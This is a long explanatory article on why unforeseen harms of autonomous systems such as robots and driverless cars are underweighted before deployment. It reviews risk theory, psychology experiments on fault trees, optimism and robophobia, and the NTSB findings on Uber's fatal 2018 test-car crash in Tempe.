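# Unforeseen harms of autonomous systems: why they are underweighted against expected benefits, and how to assess them before deployment

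## Unforeseen harm and what it means to underweight it

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in the physical world without a person deciding each action. Driverless taxis are the best-known example; others include warehouse robots, delivery drones, humanoid robots and some weapons. Before such a machine goes into service, someone, usually the manufacturer and often a regulator as well, must weigh its benefits against its harms and decide whether to allow it. The benefits are easy to name, since they are the reason for building the machine, but the harms are harder to identify. Engineers can list some of them in a safety assessment, with a probability and a severity for each, but others emerge only once the machine is working among people. Writers on engineering, computing and large public projects have argued that decision-makers give these unforeseen harms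 too little weight in advance, and often none.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Harm is injury or damage. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety vocabulary in Chinese and English, reports that the same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not *tolerable*, so a machine that is safe in this sense may still hurt someone.

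Whether a hazard turns into harm depends on where the machine is. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which covers the regulation of automated driving, gives the example of a vehicle that does not slow down properly. This has no consequences on an empty road but is a hazardous event when a pedestrian is nearby. The probability of harm depends on how often the underlying fault causes such behaviour, how long the vehicle operates where it could hurt someone, and how likely it is that someone can still control the event.

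An autonomous system can cause unforeseen harm without any part of it failing. A vision system that does not recognise an overturned lorry may be working exactly as its designers intended. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses this kind of risk under the name "safety of the intended functionality", which covers gaps in what a system can do, limits on its performance and foreseeable misuse. These hazards are hard to list because there is no broken part to start from.

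### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and "willfully unforeseen"

An unforeseen harm is one that the people who decided to deploy the system had not identified, whether or not they could have. An unforeseeable harm is one that no reasonable analysis at the time would have identified. After an accident, people tend to call the harm unforeseeable when they can show only that they did not foresee it.

*Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body of computing researchers, describes many harms from technology as "willfully unforeseen", meaning that a proper analysis would have found them but nobody did one. Bliss and colleagues assume that very few harms are deliberate. They attribute the missing analysis mostly to incentives. Companies promote people for writing code and for other local gains,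 and universities promote them for papers and grants, so hardly anyone is rewarded for asking what could go wrong. The people who will live with a technology can often see its harms easily, but its developers may never talk to them. Bliss and colleagues conclude that developers are responsible for harms they should have foreseen, even if they did not foresee them.

"Willfully" is a strong word for this mechanism, since an engineer whose bonus depends on shipping a feature may never have decided to ignore anything. The paper also argues from examples, such as automated hiring systems that reproduced sexist and racist practices, and does not count how many unforeseen harms a proper analysis would have caught. The distinction still holds despite both objections, because it depends on whether the analysis was possible, not on anyone's state of mind.

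One of their examples is driverless cars, which may well use less energy per mile but could still raise total emissions if they lead people to travel more. Economists call this a Jevons paradox. If emissions per mile fall by a fifth, total emissions rise once mileage grows by more than a quarter. Researchers had published on this possibility by 2017, so anyone who omits it from an assessment today can hardly call it unforeseeable.

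In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed five reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. The first is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on an action. The second is error, which includes applying a habit that worked in earlier cases to one where it does not. The third is immediate interest, when people want the intended result so much that they do not consider what else may follow. The fourth is basic values, which can have a similar effect when people believe an action is right or forbidden and so do not ask about its long-run results. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction, a forecast that becomes false because it changes people's behaviour. For example, a confident announcement that a robot will always keep clear of people may lead people to stop keeping clear of the robot.

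*Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society* (Dana, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) applies Merton's five causes to robotics, but its summary replaces his "immediate interest" with "willful ignorance". Willful ignorance is close to what Bliss and colleagues rediscovered. Of Merton's causes, ignorance most plainly produces harms that nobody could have foreseen. Error and interest mostly produce harms that a more careful or less eager analyst would have caught.

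### The claim as a sum

The claim about underweighting becomes exact once it takes the form of an equation:

net value = benefits − listed harms − unlisted harms

Listed harms have an entry in the risk assessment, and each is counted as its probability times its size. Unlisted harms are possible harms that no entry covers. Underweighting them means treating their total as smaller than the evidence warrants. Assessments often count them as zero, though seldom because anyone argued for that value. Leaving a row out of a spreadsheet gives the same total as entering zero.

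A hypothetical robot delivery service brings benefits worth $10 million a year, and its risk assessment lists harms with an expected cost of $4 million, so the service seems to be worth $6 million a year. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion loss from something not on the list, that adds an expected cost of $10 million a year (0.01 × $1 billion). The service then has an expected loss of $4 million a year, even though every entry on the original list was correct.

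In this example, the break-even chance of the loss is 0.6% a year. Nobody could tell 0.6% from 1% by watching the service run. Even at 1%, the chance of ten years without the loss is about 90%, so the manager who left out the last term will most likely have a clean record.

But it is not obvious where the 1% would come from, or whether anyone can put a probability on a harm they have not thought of. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public debate, defends the use of rough figures when a choice cannot wait for good ones. The engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is one of the options, leaving out a probability amounts to assuming one.

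This defence has a problem. If rough figures are admissible, a critic can justify rejecting any project by imagining a big enough disaster. For example, a loss of 1 trillion dollars with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 has the same effect on the calculation as the billion-dollar loss above. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". The essay's reply is that the probabilities people claim for disaster from advanced AI are far from tiny. That may be so, but it does not help when assessing a delivery robot. The words "than the evidence warrants" have to exclude imagined disasters by requiring some evidence for the harm.

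### Reasons to think the unlisted term is not zero

One reason is purely logical. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

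The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is flawed. The second half of the formula then adds one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's own figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is at the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

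A safety argument can be unsound because its list of hazards is incomplete, so the formula applies directly. For most estimates, a flaw in the argument could as easily mean that the danger is smaller than the report's figure as that it is larger. When the estimate is extremely low, a flaw more likely means that the danger is larger, because almost any other value would be higher. The correction therefore matters most for claims that a disaster is next to impossible, and makes little difference to an assessment that already puts the chance at 10%. The correction is also smaller when there is a second, independent argument for safety.

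*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, measures the gap between calculated and actual risk in spaceflight. Engineers calculate a spacecraft's risk by listing accident scenarios and adding up their probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues compared a late risk model of the Space Shuttle, built with knowledge of both its fatal accidents, with what a detailed assessment would have found without that knowledge. Just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke up, the actual risk of losing the crew was about five times what such an assessment would have predicted. Before the 87th flight, it was still about three times the prediction. They also found that across 19 families of launch vehicle, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with a long-run average of about 7%. They argue that leaving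 out a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks amounts to assuming those risks are small. A NASA (2013) presentation likewise gives these risks the most weight early in a system's life, which is when people decide whether to deploy it.

These figures do not apply directly to robots. A fleet of driverless taxis makes thousands of trips a day, so its common faults show up far sooner than a rocket's. The two Shuttle accidents were also not strictly unlisted, because engineers knew before *Challenger* that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and before *Columbia* that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both risks. The factor of five therefore mainly reflects errors in estimating risks that somebody could have listed. It shows that a careful list can greatly understate the total risk, but not how much of the shortfall came from things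 nobody had imagined.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, requires developers to show that the remaining risk from *unknown* hazardous scenarios meets criteria set in advance, and to keep monitoring the vehicles once they are in use. This requirement does not itself provide a method for bounding that risk, but a developer who follows the standard cannot assume the risk is zero.

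### Why autonomy can enlarge it

Robots did well for decades in factories, which Dana and colleagues describe as highly structured, accurately known and safely enclosed settings. Engineers there decide what the robot will meet, so they can come close to listing every hazard. They can't control a street or a kitchen in the same way, and children, floods, parades and pets can appear in combinations that nobody listed. The list misses more hazards as the surroundings become more open.

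Copying a program makes matters worse because every vehicle that runs it shares its flaws, whereas a bad human driver drives only one car. Imagine 1,000 robots, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, there will be about one a year, and the operator can learn from it. If they all have the same trigger, there may be no accidents for centuries and then 1,000 at once. When many machines fail at once from a shared cause, it is called correlated failure. The expected number of accidents is the same in both cases, but a small trial would probably reveal nothing in the second.

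People at the controls also catch many hazards that no engineer listed. A driver who sees something odd in the road, for example, can brake without having read about it in a risk assessment. Removing these people may reduce the chance that someone brings a hazardous event under control. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, described the extreme case of a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of its type do the same.

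Unforeseen harm need not be large in every case. A machine that replaces human operators removes the listed harms caused by their getting drunk or falling asleep. One software update can fix a whole fleet. Dana and colleagues also observe that buyers often adopt an innovation slowly and by choice, which leaves time for news of problems to spread. They describe as a conjecture their view that *all* robot systems will have unintended consequences, some of which may become fully clear only after deployment.

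### Unforeseen benefits

The equation should also include a term for unlisted benefits, since machines can turn out better than their makers expected. If those benefits were usually as large as the unlisted harms, a decision-maker could ignore both and do no worse on average. The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about development projects in a 1967 book, after studying 11 of them. He argued that a "Hiding Hand" conceals difficulties from planners, who would otherwise never begin, and that once they are committed, their ingenuity typically more than makes up for the trouble.

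Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. On average, costs were 39% higher than estimated and benefits 10% lower. Hirschman's pattern held in 22% of the 327 projects that had data on both. One example is a light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany, which ran 78% over budget and then drew far more passengers than its planners had forecast. Replying to critics in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) agreed that such cases occur but denied that they are typical.

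Railways and dams are quite different from robots, and the study measured benefits by first-year use and costs by construction spending, so it would not count an injured bystander. It still gives a reason not to assume that good surprises will cancel out bad ones, though it does not justify assuming that bad surprises outweigh good ones everywhere. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that studies of cost-benefit analysis in American regulation, based on rather small samples, found many errors in both directions but no systematic bias. They credit this partly to technical competence and partly to analysts who are well insulated from politics but accountable to the public. A company that assesses its own robot before launch may have the competence, but it has a stake in the result.

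## Experiments on how people judge risks they cannot picture

A company's stake in its own robot is one reason to doubt its estimate of unlisted harms. But people with nothing to gain also underestimate what a list leaves out, and psychologists have measured by how much. In other experiments, people erred in the opposite direction, exaggerating rare dangers and distrusting machines that outperform humans.

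### The car that would not start

Engineers who assess a new technology often have no accident record to work from. They may instead draw a fault tree, a diagram that branches down from a failure to its possible causes, and then to the causes of those. Someone has to decide which branches to include. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked whether readers notice when some are missing, using the example of a car that fails to start.

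The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh covered "all other problems". A later chapter by the same three psychologists, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), reports that 93 college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups were told that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. They then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays fell under each branch.

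Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 7.8% to "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches would have attributed 46.8% to "other" if they had allowed for the missing causes, but they attributed only 14.0%. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, raising the battery's share from 26% to 43%.

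| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if it had absorbed the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics in the last row were professionals with about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which slightly overstates their insensitivity. Mechanics who saw the full tree assigned about 38 percentage points to the branches missing from the shortened one. Those who saw the shortened tree moved about 16 of these points, or 41%, into "other", while students with the same tree moved only 16% of what was missing. Still, the groups of mechanics were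 small (13 and 16 people), and even they failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. The gaps in the list had lowered their estimate of the total risk, as well as distorting how they divided it up. The lower total matters more for decisions about deployment. In the equation from the previous section, it corresponds to people putting the unlisted term too close to zero, even when they have nothing to gain from a low estimate.

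These experiments compared participants' answers with each other, not with a garage's repair records. If students with the full tree exaggerated ignition faults, those with the shortened tree may have come closer to the truth. The results therefore show that the two sets of judgements cannot both be right, and that the layout of a page can produce the difference. Cars were also an easy case, because most participants could have recalled a faulty ignition if they had tried. Designers of a new kind of robot may have no failures to recall, so they would probably do worse, though the experiments did not test that.

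Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible causes of the shortfall. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes missing from the page come to mind less easily. Ambiguity arises when a reader is unsure where a problem belongs, so a fault in the wiring to the starter might be counted as a battery problem if no other heading fits better. Credibility is readers' trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That trust is fairly sensible, and would be more so with a professional safety assessment than with a psychologist's questionnaire, but it could also make gaps harder to notice in a polished assessment than in a rough one.

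Experts err in a similar way when they estimate a range for a quantity. People asked for a range that has a 98% chance of containing the true value should miss 2% of the time, but in the experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, they missed between 20% and 50% of the time. In one example, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and had erred independently, this would happen less than 1% of the time, although engineers who share a method tend to miss together.

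Slovic and colleagues also list ways experts overlook paths to disaster, several of which could apply almost unchanged to robots. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls, because they had not followed how the parts worked as a whole. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Multiplying five small failure probabilities would have given a tiny number that ignored the possibility of one fire damaging every system. Dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains, where the rarer floods then do so much more damage that the average yearly loss goes up.

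### Why a longer list looks more dangerous

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of these effects. They propose that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description calls up a certain amount of evidence in its favour, its "support". If s stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

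P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A covers two separate possibilities, A1 and A2. The theory's main assumption is then:

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Spelling out the contents of a category, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can therefore raise its support. Someone judging whether a household robot will injure anybody this year might give "an injury" a support of 1 and "no injury" a support of 9, for a judged probability of 10%. If a friend then mentions falls on the stairs, trapped fingers, battery fires and any other injury, the supports of these might add up to 2. The judged probability would rise to 2/11, or 18%, though nobody has learned anything new about the robot.

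Unpacking the alternative to a harm lowers the judged chance of that harm. A brochure that describes how the robot stops at stairs, detects fingers and monitors its battery is unpacking "no injury", so readers judge an injury less likely. If the brochure then groups everything else under "residual risks", it describes only the safe outcome in detail. This may be unintentional, because an engineer who built the safeguards knows a great deal about them and has much less to say about what they will fail to catch.

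The fault-tree results fit this account. When Fischhoff and colleagues split a single branch into two, people judged the problems in it to be more important. When they folded three branches into "other", people judged those problems to be less important. The theory also predicts a weaker effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, but the effect was still large in the car experiment, where people gave counts out of 100.

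People's judgements do not always fit support theory's formula, which implies that the probabilities they give to an event and to its opposite add up to one. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below one in the experiments reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The theory also has no rule for when to stop unpacking a risk. If unpacking tends to raise an estimate, an opponent of a project could keep subdividing its hazards until any machine looked unacceptable. The theory predicts that a ten-line list and a hundred-line list will produce different estimates of the same risk, but which estimate is more accurate depends on how often the machine fails.

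### When benefits change the judgement of risk

People can also underweight unlisted harms before anyone draws up a list. Researchers have known since the 1970s that the more useful people think a technology is, the less dangerous they tend to think it is. They rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk. Yet actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tolerate some dangerous activities that are useful but would ban most that were dangerous and useless.

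Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked the pattern to people's general feelings about an activity. Those who liked an activity judged its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the reverse. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people base both judgements on an overall feeling of good or bad, which psychologists call "affect". The alternative explanation was that people weigh risk against benefit and report the net result, whichever of the two they are asked to rate.

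To tell these apart, Finucane and colleagues limited some people's time to answer, since feelings come faster than weighing. Fifty-four students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power. An on-screen countdown gave 28 of them 5.2 seconds for each rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When the correlation was calculated across students for each item, it was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For nuclear power, it went from −0.07 without time pressure to −0.30 with it. This is modest support for the idea from a small sample.

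In another experiment, more directly relevant to deployment, Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, and found that this also changed people's judgement of the other. For example, a text about the advantages of nuclear power could make it seem safer without mentioning safety.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from Britain. Each participant rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. The effect held up, with one exception. Telling people that a technology had high benefits lowered their estimate of its risk, but telling them that it had low benefits, for example that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors, did not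 raise it.

That exception makes the finding more of a problem for deployment decisions, because the information that does change people's risk estimates is the kind every developer supplies. A proposal for a robot opens with what the robot will do for its users, so a reader's estimate of the risk may already have dropped by the time they reach the hazards.

Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original one shows that feelings are the mechanism. Readers may infer that a useful product comes from competent people, who will also have made it safe. If so, independent evidence about safety should replace that inference, but if feelings are the mechanism, a reader who already likes the machine may discount the evidence.

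### Optimism among users and developers

Slovic and colleagues cite studies in which most people believed they were better drivers than average, more likely than average to live past 80, and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism. Slovic and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from perceiving misleading experience accurately. A bad driver who speeds and follows too closely still completes trip after trip without a crash, and each one seems to confirm the driver's skill. The manager of the delivery robots in the previous section, who has a 90% chance of ten clean years, is in the same position.

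The standard evidence for this bias is weaker than it looks. The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that most people can be at below-average risk. If 5 people in 100 will get a disease, the average risk is 5%, but the other 95 will never get it and would be right to call themselves safer than average if they knew. So when a harm is rare, as serious robot accidents should be, a majority claiming to be safer than average does not prove that people are mistaken. The point about misleading experience still holds because it does not depend on comparing people with an average.

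Evidence on developers comes from their written accounts of their work's social impact. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the possible social impact of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read 35 of the accepted papers to see how they did this. Some authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harm" to mean war, mass disaster or an obstacle to using the technology. Others attributed the danger to careless engineers or malicious users at later stages. Some used the statement to promote their work, or weighed the harms against unrelated benefits. In one paper, the authors wrote that a failure of their method would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

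Other authors did better by naming several groups the work might affect, giving examples of how it could go wrong, or admitting that they could not tell. But Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that even admitting uncertainty can become a way to avoid the question. They also doubt the value of checklists, which tend to be too general and may limit which harms people imagine. The fault-tree experiment gives reason to expect this, since a checklist, like a pruned fault tree, leaves out some possible failures.

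Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that these gaps come from a failure of imagination, but their evidence does not rule out other explanations. They do not report how many of the 35 papers showed each fault. Many of the authors were describing abstract mathematics, where there may have been little to foresee, and all of them had just finished a paper that they wanted people to admire. Promoting their own work looks more like Merton's "immediate interest", or the incentives that Bliss and colleagues blame, than a lack of imagination. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show that developers are worse at this than other people.

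People can trust a machine too much even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm, and the robot directed people to an exit they had not used before. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it fail minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed some people towards a dark room with no visible way out, and most of them did not leave by the door they had come in through.

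It is hard to know how much of this would happen in a real fire, because volunteers at a university may reasonably assume that the researchers will keep them safe. But the result matters for any safety assessment that relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes, as Uber relied on the safety driver in its test car in Tempe in 2018. A person who follows the machine when it errs is no safeguard against those errors, and an assessor who treats the person's errors as independent of the machine's will greatly underestimate the combined risk.

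### Fear of rare dangers and of machines

Some of the same researchers also provide evidence for the opposite error. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how many people in the United States die each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They estimated that botulism killed 183 people a year, when it killed about 2, and that tornadoes killed 564, when they killed about 99. They put deaths from diabetes at about 1,500, when it killed nearly 39,000.

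Newspapers cover dramatic deaths disproportionately. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but two American newspapers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The causes of death that people overestimated were largely those that the papers covered most. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that editors may be following their readers' interests as well as shaping them. People also find very small numbers difficult, and may give too high a figure for anything they consider possible, so not all of the error comes from fear.

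Merely discussing a hazard can make it seem more likely. When biologists raised the remote possibility of laboratories releasing dangerous new organisms made with recombinant DNA, people first praised them for acting responsibly. Then the scarier scenarios got the publicity, and some of the scientists came to regret speaking up. Efendic and colleagues note that early research found that dread also did much to determine which risks the public would accept.

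In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) studied people's tendency to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, which could make many stories about robot disasters seem more likely than they are. He showed participants three spinners, each a disc with a dark sector, and asked how likely it was that all three arrows would stop in the dark. If the spins are independent, the combined probability is the product of the individual ones, so three spinners with a one-in-four chance each give 1 in 64. The combined probability can never exceed that of the least likely spinner. Fewer than half of the participants consistently kept their estimates within that limit, and the participants as a group greatly overestimated the combined probability. Those who did stay within the limit still overestimated the smallest combined probabilities.

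Some of Fischhoff's participants judged the same spinners as a risk from hazardous waste, in which a landfill had to leak, someone had to come into contact with the chemicals, and the contact had to cause illness. Accident scenarios for autonomous systems often have this form, such as when a sensor fails, the backup misses the fault, and a child runs into the road. Each step sounds plausible and the steps make a good story, so listeners may forget to multiply the probabilities and so overestimate the risk. The opposite error occurred at Browns Ferry, where multiplying gave too low a number because the failures had a common cause.

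In the 2022 law review article *Robophobia*, Andrew Keane Woods argues that people routinely choose humans over machines that perform better. He draws on research into "algorithm aversion" by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including errors, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The same researchers later found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output slightly. Woods adds that patients prefer a doctor's diagnosis to a computer's even when they know the computer is more effective.

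Woods describes several kinds of bias against machines. People demand better results from machines than from humans, and clearer explanations of their decisions. They blame machines more harshly for the same error, trust them less, and let human decisions override them. Woods thinks a machine should be judged by whether it outperforms the present way of doing the job, not by whether it has flaws. On this view, it would be a mistake to reject driverless cars over one fatal crash when human drivers kill people every day.

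This rule is hard to fault for comparing known performance, and Woods does not claim that machines are always better. He accepts that badly designed algorithms can deepen discrimination and that people sometimes rely on machines too much. But the rule needs a figure for the machine's performance. A diagnostic program can have an error rate measured across thousands of past cases, while a new robot's record leaves out any correlated failure that has not happened yet. Wariness about that part of the risk is robophobia only if the new machine's unlisted harms are no larger than those of the people it replaces.

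People also dislike unknown odds. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can justify both preferences, because red and black would each need a chance below one half. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It seems to contradict the claim that people underweight unforeseen harms, because people who avoid unknown odds should give those harms more weight than the evidence warrants.

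### Whether the findings conflict

The conflicting results do not divide neatly between developers who are too optimistic about machines and a public that is too afraid of them. The people who followed a faulty robot into the smoke were members of the public, as were the students who forgot about the ignition. The mechanics, despite their expertise, made a milder version of the students' mistake. Boyarskaya and colleagues studied developers but did not compare them with any other group.

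The findings fit together better when divided by whether the harm was listed or left out. People overestimated deaths from botulism, which the study of causes of death listed, and underestimated ignition faults, which the car experiment left out. Similar groups of people made both errors. Ellsberg's urn fits this division too, because he tells everyone that the mixture is unknown. Ambiguity aversion can protect people only if they notice that something is missing, and most readers of a shortened fault tree do not.

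If this is right, we should expect people to give a harm too little weight until it happens in public, and too much afterward. Slovic and colleagues report roughly this pattern for natural disasters. People living on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can occur. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade, although the danger remains.

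The affect heuristic does not fit this distinction, because it can push the judgement of a named risk in either direction depending on whether people like the technology. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, but Robinette's participants followed a robot they had seen err. Dietvorst's forecasters had time to think and could fall back on their own judgement. Robinette's participants had a few seconds to act amid smoke, and may have thought the robot was part of the building's emergency system. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but no experiment described here varied them one at a time.

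Fearing vivid harms too much does not make up for giving too little attention to unlisted ones. The delivery service in the previous section had benefits of $10 million a year, listed harms of $4 million and unlisted harms of $10 million. A nervous public that counted the listed harms double would still value the service at $2 million a year and approve it. It would probably also demand more spending to prevent the accidents already listed.

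## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal described her death as the first involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver under set conditions. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

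The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, investigated the crash for 20 months. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the last seconds of the system's data and the company's decisions over the previous months, so readers can tell fairly exactly which parts of this harm somebody had foreseen.

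### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the limit. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
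|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

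The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains the pattern. The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a stationary object that had just appeared. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the system expected her to travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

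Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB gives this as a reason why the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which seems to go too far. By the NTSB's own account, the system could identify pedestrians anywhere, and could predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It had no built-in assumption that people outside a crosswalk might cross, so its prediction depended on a consistent classification, which it never had for Herzberg.

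The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay for any situation that required braking harder than about 0.7 g or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. During the delay, the system checked whether the hazard was real and searched for a path around it. The operator could also take over, but she received no alert that the delay had begun. Uber said it feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 70 feet from Herzberg when the delay started and travelled about 60 feet during it.

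Even then, the car did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a collision, not merely make one less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The XC90 comes from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which can detect pedestrians. Uber arranged with Volvo for them to switch off whenever its own system was driving. The companies said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority.

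Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Previously, one person watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. But using the tablet meant looking away from the road, and the NTSB points out that a second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the first to pay attention.

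These decisions and the delay before braking all had practical reasons, and each made the operator's attention more important. The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo equipment it replaced.

Volvo later simulated what its own equipment would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated warning came 2.5 seconds before the time of the real impact, and braking began 1.4 seconds before it.

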